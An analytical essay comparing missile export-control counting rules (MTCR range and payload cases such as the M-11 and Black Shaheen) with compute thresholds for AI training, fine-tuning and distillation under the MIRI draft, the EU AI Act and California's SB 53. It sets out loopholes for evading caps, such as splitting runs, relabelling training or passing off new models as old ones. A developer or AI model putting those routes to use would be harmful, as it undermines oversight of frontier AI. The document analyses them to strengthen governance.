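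1. It weighs 4,800 kg at launch and 1,800 kg at burnout.
2. The speed gained is 2,300 × ln(4,800 ÷ 1,800) ≈ 2,256 metres per second.
3. After losses, 1,656 metres per second remain.
4. Over short distances, range is roughly speed² ÷ 9.8, where 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. That gives about 280 km.

The advertised figures are true, and they fall 20 km short of the line. Now change only the payload:

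| Payload | Speed after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 1,656 m/s | 280 km |
| 730 kg | 1,713 m/s | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 1,927 m/s | 379 km |
| 200 kg | 2,281 m/s | 531 km |

The buyer can extend the missile's range without a new engine or extra fuel. Making the warhead 70 kg lighter raises the range to 300 km, and with a 500 kg payload the missile flies almost 80 km farther than that, so it belongs in Category I. This arithmetic is simplified (for example, it treats the Earth as flat and assumes the same losses for every payload), but a more careful calculation would be unlikely to change the category, even though it would change the distances.

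Conversely, a heavier payload shortens a missile's range. The American M57, a version of the Army's ATACMS missile, has a maximum range of 300 km with a 221 kg warhead, according to Binnie's *US approves more ballistic missiles for UAE*. With a 500 kg payload it would fall short of 300 km, so it is outside Category I. The practical way to classify a missile is to estimate how far it would fly with a 500 kg payload, even if nobody has built a 500 kg warhead for it.

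### Inherent capability

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) agreed that each government would "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload when reviewing an export. The agreement appears in the introduction to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the list of controlled items. The annex defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface, and payload as the total mass it can carry or deliver "that is not used to maintain flight".

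The technical notes to these definitions rule out several ways of arriving at a lower figure:

| A seller's reason for a lower figure | Rule in the annex |
|---|---|
| The tank is only partly full | Range assumes a full load of fuel |
| The operator's radio link reaches only 250 km | Data links and other outside limits do not count |
| The drone has to fly home again | An unmanned aircraft's range is one-way |
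| The missile flies low to avoid radar | An unmanned aircraft's range assumes its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude |
| The explosive weighs only 450 kg | Payload also includes fuzes, and removable supports and decoys |

The notes treat cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft. With rules like these, Kissinger would not have had to ask what flight profile the Soviets had assumed in their range figure for the Backfire.

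Together, the definitions and the trade-off instruction base the test on a system's inherent capability. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* warns that this capability "may differ significantly from manufacturers specifications or intended operational concept". The annex also defines "capable of" as suitable for a purpose, whether or not anyone has configured the item for it. This test is stricter than the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, which depended on how far a missile had flown in tests. That rule would hardly work for export controls, because the buyer might conduct the first long-range test after delivery.

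Inherent capability clearly covers a change of payload, because the annex directly mentions trading payload for range. It is less clear whether it covers a missile that the buyer rebuilds, perhaps with a bigger fuel tank. The range note refers to "the design characteristics of the system", which suggests the design as sold.

The test also puts space launchers and the sounding rockets that carry scientific instruments in Category I, because their owners could replace the satellite or instruments with a warhead. Missile defence interceptors are also difficult to classify. Nautilus Institute estimated that a naval interceptor based on the American Standard Missile could fly about 2,500 km if fired at a target on the ground. That range alone does not put it in Category I, which also requires the ability to carry a 500 kg payload. The heaviest Standard Missile that the institute listed weighs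 1,341 kg at launch, so such a payload would be more than a third of its weight. Larger interceptors can come closer to the threshold. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* says a restrictive reading of the regime blocked foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3 interceptor for years, before Germany bought it.

### The M-11

Reference works usually list China's M-11, a truck-mounted ballistic missile, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 800 kg, the same figures as the invented missile above. The masses in that example are not the M-11's, so 379 km is not an estimate for the real missile. On the advertised figures alone, China could sell M-11s to Pakistan without exporting a Category I system.

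China did not belong to the regime, but in 1992 it agreed to follow the guidelines. In May 1993 American officials said that China was breaking its pledge, and in August the United States imposed penalties, according to two New York Times reports cited in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020).

The United States and China disagreed about both what China had shipped and how to classify it. China denied breaking its promise. In 1993 the United States imposed penalties for transfers of Category II items, meaning missile parts and technology, because it had not formally concluded that complete missiles had reached Pakistan.

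The United States and China settled the classification first. In October 1994 the United States agreed to lift the penalties, and China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. Under that wording, China could no longer use the M-11's advertised figures to exempt it. The American position had already been the stronger one, because a missile that flies 280 km with 800 kg needs only 7% more range to reach 300 km, and removing 300 kg from its payload would almost certainly provide that.

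The dispute over the shipments lasted longer. The United States did not formally conclude until November 2000 that Chinese organisations had sent Category I items to Pakistan. At the same time, it waived the penalties on those organisations in return for another Chinese promise about missile exports. China had by then accepted the American definition for six years, but a better definition provided no way to find out what a shipment contained.

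### Black Shaheen

The next big dispute was between allies. In the 1990s France offered the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen, from the same family as the Anglo-French Storm Shadow. The standard Storm Shadow can fly about 500 km. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* says the export version had a range of 290 km and a certified payload below 500 kg, so on paper it was within both the range and payload limits.

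The United States objected that the missile still belonged in Category I. According to Jeffrey Lewis's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), France and Britain had calculated the range at sea level, although the missile flew higher, where it used less fuel. The US Air Force's intelligence centre listed the range as more than 400 km. The choice of altitude could explain the whole gap. If the missile used 40% more fuel per kilometre at sea level, a range of 290 km there would be about 406 km at its best altitude.

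The missile's lower payload probably did not exempt it either. Suppose it weighed 1,300 kg, about as much as a Storm Shadow, and flew 400 km with a 400 kg payload. Another 100 kg would make it about 8% heavier. A cruise missile's range falls roughly in proportion as its weight rises, so it would still fly about 370 km with 500 kg, provided the larger warhead fitted inside.

Lewis had also seen reports that the manufacturer reduced the missile's fuel load. Under the current annex, that would lower the missile's range only if the tank itself was smaller, because range is now calculated with a full tank.

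Britain had applied a stricter standard to a rival for the same contract. Barrie reported in *Flight International* that the Ministry of Defence rejected the first version of GEC-Marconi's Centaur missile because a buyer could increase its range too easily. The ministry approved a revised design. By considering how a customer might later modify the missile, the ministry went further than the annex's range definition does even today.

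When France made the sale, the regime had no agreed definitions of range or payload, so the American complaint had stronger support in engineering than in the regime's text. The trade-off between range and payload was relevant, but it did not settle the altitude at which range should be measured. The members settled this in Warsaw in September 2002, when they agreed that the range of a cruise missile or drone would assume "the most fuel-efficient flight profile". Speier said the new language "closed some very important loopholes", according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*.

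The exports continued. In October 2006, British officials told American officials that an upgrade of Saudi Arabia's Tornado aircraft would probably include missiles like those sold to the Emirates. In April 2007, a photographer in Britain took a picture of a Saudi aircraft with a Storm Shadow. Lewis thought Britain and Saudi Arabia had reached a deal by late 2009, though neither had confirmed it, and he was surprised by how little anyone objected.

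Britain could have applied the new definition correctly and still made the sale, because a government can accept that a missile is in Category I and decide that an export is one of the rare exceptions. The 2002 change settled how to measure a missile but left the selling government to decide whether to export it.

### Just under 300 km

Other manufacturers have also stayed close to the range limit. Russia and India gave the range of their BrahMos cruise missile as 290 km, and the export version of Pakistan's Taimoor has a range of up to 295 km, according to Aviation Week's *Pakistan’s GIDS Cruises Into Middle East Market With Standoff Weapons* (2026).

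A stated range below 300 km is an advantage even for a missile with a light warhead, which would be outside Category I anyway but still falls into Category II if its range is 300 km or more. A range that is truly below 300 km with any payload keeps the complete missile out of both categories. An advertised range of 290 km does not establish that, because the missile may exceed 300 km with a slightly lighter warhead.

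Lewis accepted that BrahMos complied with the regime but thought it was easy to modify for longer range. A Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, agreed, telling an Indian news agency that Russia was "not keen" on selling the missile to other countries, partly because a buyer could extend its range. India joined the regime in 2016 and tested a BrahMos with a reported range of about 450 km the following year. A missile's developers can extend its range more easily than a customer can, but the test supports the general's point that 290 km was not a physical limit of the design.

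### Drones and the speed test

The regime's members included reconnaissance and target drones in Category I alongside cruise missiles. Few drones in the 1980s were large enough for that to matter. By the 2010s, American drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk met the definition easily, and the presumption of denial applied to them as it did to ballistic missiles.

American officials thought this made little sense. A large propeller-driven drone can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but it is slow and fairly easy to shoot down, and a country with only a few nuclear warheads would be unlikely to risk one on it. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, wrote in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that such drones technically met the definition but did not pose the threat the regime's founders had in mind.

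The United States raised the issue with the other members in 2017 and made a formal proposal in March 2018. The proposal would move drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h to Category II. Cruise missiles would stay in Category I at any speed, so the proposal defined cruise missiles and included a method for measuring speed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

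The proposal needed that definition because some cruise missiles also fly at around 800 km/h. The annex groups drones and cruise missiles together and has no general rule for telling them apart. The INF Treaty had a similar gap, so Russia could argue that armed Predators were banned cruise missiles.

Members discussed the American proposal at meetings including five of technical experts and two plenaries, but never reached the consensus the regime requires to change its rules. Ford said many members supported the proposal. He blamed "foot-dragging by some" and complained that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block a reform indefinitely. He presumably meant Russia, which is a member.

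### Changing the policy without changing the rule

On July 24, 2020, the United States adopted the speed test on its own, without changing the annex. It would treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as if they were in Category II.

Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because a presumption of denial is not a ban. He compared it with the presumption of innocence, which a prosecutor can overcome with evidence. He thought that members had wrongly come to treat the presumption of denial as a prohibition, and that the United States was now explaining when it could be overcome.

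He was right that the guidelines permit exceptions and leave each decision to the exporting government, but his comparison with a criminal trial weakens his argument. A court overcomes the presumption of innocence for one defendant, using evidence about that person. The American policy set aside the presumption against export for a whole class of drones before anyone had applied to buy one. The United States still promised to review each sale, but it had adopted a policy for these drones on which the members had failed to reach consensus.

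The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added to it. A memorandum of January 3, 2025, summarised in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), gave officials more freedom to approve Category I exports to "certain partners" with strong export controls, covering missiles and space launchers as well as drones. It was meant to strengthen allies and support AUKUS, the defence partnership with Australia and Britain. The presumption of denial and the ban on exporting factories remained.

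The second Trump administration went further for drones. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) gave the F-16 as an example and reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

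In 2020 the United States had moved slower drones from one of the regime's categories to the other. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, so by comparing drones with fighters, the United States was now using a standard from outside it. Officials promised to keep taking nonproliferation into account. The announcement, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, did not mention a speed limit. Cruise missiles did not benefit from the change, so the unwritten distinction between a drone and a cruise missile became more important.

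A different department controls exports of civilian drones, and its rules kept the old thresholds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* let companies send some long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence, but only if the drones could not carry 500 kg for 300 km.

The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, issued a final version that took effect on August 13. The law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that companies can now send most civilian drones that stay up for less than three hours to most countries without a licence. The drones must also have a range below 300 km. This limit is necessary because a drone can fly farther than that in under three hours. At 150 km/h, for example, it covers 375 km in two and a half hours.

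### Should drones have stayed in Category I?

Ford's main practical argument was that if members of the regime refuse to sell large drones, buyers can go to countries outside it that attach fewer conditions. China is not a member, though it has promised to follow the guidelines, and press reports and outside experts have named it as an exporter of Category I drones. By refusing to sell, the United States may therefore lose the sale and any influence over how the buyer uses the drone, without keeping the buyer from getting one.

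Karako makes a similar argument and adds that Ukraine was flying Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022 because of the regime. But *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that their technology would fall into enemy hands. A looser reading of the regime would not have removed that concern, so the example is weaker than it looks.

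The comparison with fighters is a better argument for reclassification. An F-16 can carry much more than 500 kg much farther than 300 km, and it is faster and harder to shoot down than a Reaper. If the United States can sell F-16s case by case, it is hard to explain why a slower aircraft with a smaller load should face a stricter rule just because its pilot is on the ground.

On the opposing side, some experts have long worried that a hostile government could turn a drone into a cruise missile or use its technology to build one. Drones might also spread chemical or biological agents, and low speed is less of a drawback for that purpose. But the RAND Corporation, in reports from 2014 and 2018, played down the danger that drones would spread weapons of mass destruction, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any country was acquiring drones to make cruise missiles.

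Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, was more concerned about the precedent. In a 2018 speech he warned that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because those too were becoming ordinary weapons. He later argued in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that if the United States relied on "national discretion" to arm its friends, it would find it harder to stop other countries from doing the same.

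The first of his warnings has proved fairly accurate. Within seven years of his speech, the January 2025 memorandum eased exports of missiles as well as drones. Karako now recommends a presumption of approval for close allies, covering faster and more lethal missiles. Neither fact proves that the drone policy caused the change, since AUKUS and the needs of allies were separate reasons for the memorandum. But the argument that drones are now normal weapons also applies to many missiles, and Karako makes it for both.

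There is less evidence for Van Diepen's warning about other countries, and a recent step by China is partly evidence against it. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that on October 19, 2026, China tightened its drone controls for some higher-risk items and eased procedures for products in wide civilian use. China adopted the same three-hour figure that the United States had put into force two months earlier.

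On the merits, the case for treating slow drones differently is stronger. The 500 kg and 300 km figures were a reasonable way to identify a missile that could deliver an early nuclear weapon, and a Reaper is poorly suited to delivering one. The way the United States made the change is harder to defend. The M-11 and Black Shaheen disputes ended with wording that the other side had accepted, and Washington could then hold it to that wording. Many members supported the American treatment of drones, but it never became a common rule, so a government that wants to exempt a different weapon can cite the American example without adopting the American limits.

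## Whether fine-tuning counts as new training under a compute cap

Under a compute cap, fine-tuning could count as a new training run, as a continuation of the old one, or not at all. SALT II's negotiators faced a similar question about modernised missiles.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the fullest draft of a compute cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. No government has adopted it, but its definitions are detailed enough to test.

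### Three thresholds and a date

The draft sets limits at three levels of computation:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a government must report a training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal, unless a central technical body has made an exception for something like medical technology.

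Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, 73 days to reach 10^23, and two years to reach 10^24.

Fine-tuning clearly counts as training under the draft, which defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters and lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. The draft makes the usual distinction between pre-training, the run that "initially" optimises the parameters, and post-training. But it also counts any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training.

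The 2026 versions kept these numbers. A conference paper by Scher and colleagues kept the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and referred readers to the 2025 text for the full draft. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats all three thresholds. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the 10^23 limit as a ban on large-scale "fine-tuning", but the draft's definition is broader.

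For a model built before the agreement takes effect, only the date determines which compute limit applies. In continued pre-training, for example, a developer feeds an existing model more general text and trains it to predict the next token, exactly as in the original pre-training. With 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 6 × 10^11 FLOP. Once the agreement is in effect, the developer can train a new model of this size on about 1.7 trillion tokens, but can continue training an old one on only about 170 billion, even with the same data, code and chips.

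According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these were freely available to download, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could still try to prevent large modifications. If a developer could add another 10^24 FLOP to a model that started far above the cap, the cap would do little to hold back the most capable systems.

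A test based on method would also be easy to get around. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. A developer could call continued pre-training "fine-tuning", or the reverse, to get the higher limit.

The post-training limit is low enough to restrict real models. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its V3 model. Rahman lists V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The difference is roughly 7 × 10^23, or seven times the limit. Rounding may exaggerate the difference, but it is probably at least 2 × 10^23, which is still twice the limit. If V3 had existed before the agreement took effect, DeepSeek could not lawfully have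 made R1 this way.

A date test is weak because someone has to prove how old a model is. Old models of any size stay legal, so a developer that secretly trained a large model after the agreement took effect would want to pass it off as an old one. The draft's definitions include no list of existing models, and an unreleased model inside a company lacks the reliable date that a public release provides. Governments could reduce this problem by making companies register a digital fingerprint of every large model on the day the agreement takes effect.

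Another borderline case arises when a developer adds parameters to an existing model and trains it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this technique saves 20–76% of the training computation. The draft does not specify whether the result counts as an old AI or a new one. If it counts as new, the developer might claim the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP for a model that already contains much of the old model's training.

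### Whether separate runs add up

The draft bans "any post-training run" above the limit, but its definitions and its article on training have no rule for adding runs together. Suppose a developer trains an old model in twelve separate runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Together the runs use more than 10^24 FLOP, but none of them exceeds the limit.

Inspectors would have a chance to stop this, since each run is above 10^22 FLOP and needs their approval. Smaller runs need no approval. Someone with sixteen H100s, the most the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, could finish a run of just under 10^22 FLOP about once a week. Over a year, these runs would add up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the post-training limit.

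A government could reasonably answer that fifty weekly runs on the same model count as one run. The draft's definition partly supports this, because it treats a large search over training settings as a single run, even though such a search usually involves many attempts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also says people could keep post-training old models "up to the Strict Post-training threshold", which sounds more like a total for each model than a limit on each run.

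The right rule is less clear when different people do the runs. A single worldwide total for each original model would be unworkable, because thousands of people may fine-tune their own copies, and training one copy does nothing to the others. It would make more sense to add up all the training that went into the copy someone wants to change, but each developer would then have to pass on an honest record to the next.

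### Laws that already count computation

The European Union and California already have laws with computation thresholds, and the United States had a federal threshold until January 2025. These rules place duties on the developers of large models but don't cap training, so misclassifying a model does less harm than it would under a ban.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and count any later training by the same provider as part of the same model, even after release. The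 compute used in later training is therefore added to the existing total.

Unlike the MIRI draft, the guidelines also cover reused parameters. If a developer builds a model from existing parameters, it must count the computation that produced them.

The European Commission has a different rule for a company that modifies somebody else's model. The company becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this limit. It chose a fraction over a fixed amount because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the high-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other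 general-purpose models.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

The evidence for the one-third figure is thin. The Commission justifies it by saying that it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower line, 15% of the original computation, after finding that fine-tuning improved performance by about 2% once it used 14.4% of that computation. That gain is small, and they warned that their estimates of computation savings came from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. They also accepted the common view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's general abilities without adding much to them.

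That view is weaker now that companies rely so much on reinforcement learning. By the rounded figures above, DeepSeek used about a fifth as much computation to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3. If an outside company had done this, it would have crossed the 15% line but not the EU's.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, proposes instead judging a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed. Evaluators could compare the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified models directly, or use the computation and data in the modification as a rough guide. Direct comparison is closer to what regulators care about, but it is possible only after training. That timing is acceptable for a law that imposes duties, but much less so for a compute cap.

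California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. But the law imposes duties only on a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model, so training done by other companies does not count against it.

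An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set fixed thresholds for modifications. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The American federal rule was the vaguest. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then continued training on general data and called it fine-tuning. The phrase "was trained" fits later training as well as the first run, so the better reading is that fine-tuning counted. The order ended before anyone had to settle the question.

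### One model and five companies

Suppose that company A trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, later adds 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and then releases the parameters. Company B fine-tunes the model for medicine, and C adapts B's version for insurance. D continues general training on C's version, and E does the same with D's. All five companies offer their models in Europe and California. Suppose also that the MIRI agreement takes effect just after A's first run.

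| Training | FLOP | MIRI draft | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first run | 5 × 10^25 | Legal, because it came before the agreement | A has the duties of a high-risk provider | Below the threshold |
| A's reinforcement learning | 1.3 × 10^25 | Banned | Same model, new total of 6.3 × 10^25 | Same total, still below |
| B's fine-tuning | 8 × 10^22 | Legal with approval | B is not a provider | B has no duties |
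| C's fine-tuning | 8 × 10^22 | Legal with approval, unless runs add up | C is not a provider | C has no duties |
| D's general training | 2 × 10^25 | Banned | D is not a provider, at 32% of A's total | D has no duties |
| E's general training | 2 × 10^25 | Banned | E is not a provider, at 32% or less | E has no duties |

The MIRI draft is by far the strictest of the three, and the only one that might prohibit C's run. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP is 0.2% of the computation in A's first run. B and C together used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so C's run is illegal if the limit applies to the total for that copy rather than to each run separately.

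Under the European and Californian rules, the compute count effectively restarts whenever the model changes hands. By the time all five companies have finished, the model has been trained with a total of about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. California would have treated A as a frontier developer if it had done all this work itself, but because the five companies shared it, none of them has duties under SB 53.

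In Europe, A is still responsible for the model it released, although D and E have together added almost two-thirds as much computation as A used. The guidelines treat a change in risk as unforeseeable for the original provider once a modification exceeds one-third of the original computation. Two modifications just below that threshold should be at least as hard for A to foresee as one just above it. The Commission could still decide that E is a provider, because it calls the one-third figure only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The guidelines don't specify whether E should compare its work with A's model or with D's version.

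Executive Order 14110 might have covered E's run, the last step. No company used more than 10^26 operations, but the model's combined total passed that figure during E's run. The order referred to a model, not to a developer's share of the work, which slightly favours using the combined total. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, D's and E's training would count because each exceeds 15%, while B's and C's would not.

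### The missing baseline

Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits partly by arguing that they avoid disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". The dispute over the SS-25 gives reason to doubt this, because SALT II's 5% margin was also precise but was little use without an agreed throw-weight for the SS-13. Scher and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is an inference from the two sets of rules.

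The EU's one-third rule has the same problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission, found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its computation. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP doesn't help much either, because it gives an upper limit for a group of models and no figure for any single model.

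In the example, D's legal position depends on what it knows about A's model:

| What D knows | D's line | D's 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A's full total of 6.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Just below |
| Only A's first run of 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above |
| Nothing, and it cannot make an estimate | 3.3 × 10^24 | Six times the line |

Even an honestly reported share can be far from the true one, because the guidelines accept estimates that are within 30% of the true amount, in the provider's best judgement. If A's and D's figures could each be off by 30%, a reported share of 32% could be anything from 17% to 59%. The two rules can also give different totals for the same run. The MIRI draft converts operations to a standard 16-bit format if that gives a higher total, while the EU counts every operation equally, so a run that uses 32-bit numbers could count for about twice as much under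 the draft.

A company can also choose which model to use as its baseline, much as the Soviets chose the SS-13. Under the one-third rule, it can use more computation for the modification if the original model took more computation to train, although that model is also likely to be more capable.

The parallel fails in several places. Unlike SALT II, the EU has a fallback for when the baseline is unknown. Because the fallback is strict, anyone modifying a large model has good reason to find out how much compute was used to train the original. The original developer has less reason to reveal it, since the modifier bears the extra burden.

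The two cases also differ in who knows the baseline. The Soviets knew what the SS-13 could lift, but the Americans, who had to judge the Soviet claim, did not. In Europe, a provider whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must report its computation to the Commission, so the Commission may know the baseline when the company modifying the model does not. The Commission could settle many cases by telling that company whether its planned training is above or below the line, without publishing the original provider's figure.

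A fixed limit like the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP has an advantage over a percentage because it needs no baseline. Inspectors would have to measure only the new training and establish that the model was an old one, which is a problem in itself.

The most important difference is that a missile keeps its throw-weight, so inspectors can examine it years later, whereas nobody can read a model's training computation off its finished parameters. An inspector can count the parameters but not the tokens used in training, so the total has to come from company records, chip logs or an estimate. The MIRI draft would create such records for new runs above 10^22 FLOP by requiring developers to hand over their code, data and expected computation before they start. For existing models, the records may be incomplete, and the companies that hold them may have an interest in what total they show.

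## Whose computation counts when one model teaches another

A company that fine-tunes a model starts from that model's parameters, so the obvious approach is to add the fine-tuning compute to the compute used to train the original. A distilled student usually starts with its own parameters and takes only outputs from the teacher. Its developer can truthfully report a small training run even if the teacher's training compute was far above the cap.

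### How the teaching works

In the strict sense of the word, distillation takes four steps:

1. The developer gives the teacher a piece of ordinary text.
2. At each position in the text, the teacher computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The student computes its own probabilities for the same position.
4. The training software measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's parameters to shrink it. The teacher's parameters usually stay fixed.

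A common measure of the gap is

gap = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from each position only which token actually came next. A student also learns how plausible the alternatives were, so it can improve more for the same amount of computation.

Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model has produced. For example, a teacher can write answers, and the student trains on the finished text as if people had written it. Developers also use models to add reasoning steps to maths problems, and a model can generate training data for itself.

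According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a 2026 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, strict distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell online access to their models do not fully reveal. So what people call distillation from a rival's model is usually training on synthetic data. The difference matters because one of the main proposals counts the computation behind a teacher's probabilities but not the computation behind its finished text.

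The student's own training FLOP can greatly understate the computation that went into it. An essay by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training computation. That figure exaggerates the benefit of having a teacher, because smaller models take less computation to train anyway. A fairer comparison is with similar models that had no teacher. In data that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models matched such models with 60% less computation. At that rate, a student trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like an ordinary model trained with 10^25.

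### Three counting rules

A regulator could count the computation in three ways:

- **Student-only:** count only the student's training.
- **Teacher-output:** add the computation that the teacher used to produce outputs for the student.
- **Teacher-training:** add the teacher's original training as well.

Take an invented teacher with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion. By the usual rules of thumb for training and inference, the computation comes to:

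- the teacher's training: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP;
- the student's training: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- the teacher's probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP.

Running the teacher takes over three times as much computation as training the student, because the teacher is ten times larger.

Suppose the student learns from ordinary text instead, and then trains on another 100 billion tokens of answers generated by the teacher. Generating those answers takes 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The table treats the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP as if it were a cap.

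| Rule | Teacher gives probabilities for all the text | Teacher writes 100 billion tokens of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 3 × 10^24, under | 3.0 × 10^24, under |
| Teacher-output | 1.3 × 10^25, over | 3.1 × 10^24, under |
| Teacher-training | 7.3 × 10^25, over | 6.3 × 10^25, over |

The teacher-output result in the last column assumes that the developer used every answer. Developers often have a teacher write many answers and keep only the best. If the teacher wrote 100 answers for each one kept, writing them all would take 10^25 FLOP, and the student would exceed the cap only if the regulator counted the rejected answers. Erben and colleagues mention this problem as a reason to leave such data out of the count altogether.

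### What the proposals recommend

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little computation the student used. Or it could lower the threshold for students about tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe. Either change would cover the student in the example. One of their worries is an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses only to make smaller models it can sell.

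The tenfold figure has weak support. It is based partly on student models being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and partly on reinforcement learning experiments in which older agents taught new ones. The 60% saving in the paper's graph would justify dividing the threshold by only 2.5.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting everything that a developer spends on a project, including the training of a teacher. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into whatever the rules exempt. In practice, their count depends on who owns the teacher:

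- If the teacher belongs to the developer or a formal partner, its training counts.
- If the developer pays to query someone else's model, those queries count, and the developer may estimate the computation behind them.
- If the teacher is an open model that someone else gives away, its training is exempt. The developer still counts the computation it uses to run the model.

They suggest withdrawing the exemption for a developer's own recent releases, perhaps those from the previous six months, so that a company cannot make a half-finished model exempt by publishing it. They also want a separate threshold for cost, since a developer knows what it paid for queries even when it does not know how much computation they took.

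Their main example is DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million left out the training of R1, which helped teach V3. But the released R1 was a further-trained V3. If the teacher shared V3's pre-training, adding its full total would count the same work twice. Counting only its separate training would add about a fifth to V3's total, less than the example suggests. Erben and colleagues avoid a similar problem with merged models by counting a shared base once, which would also work here.

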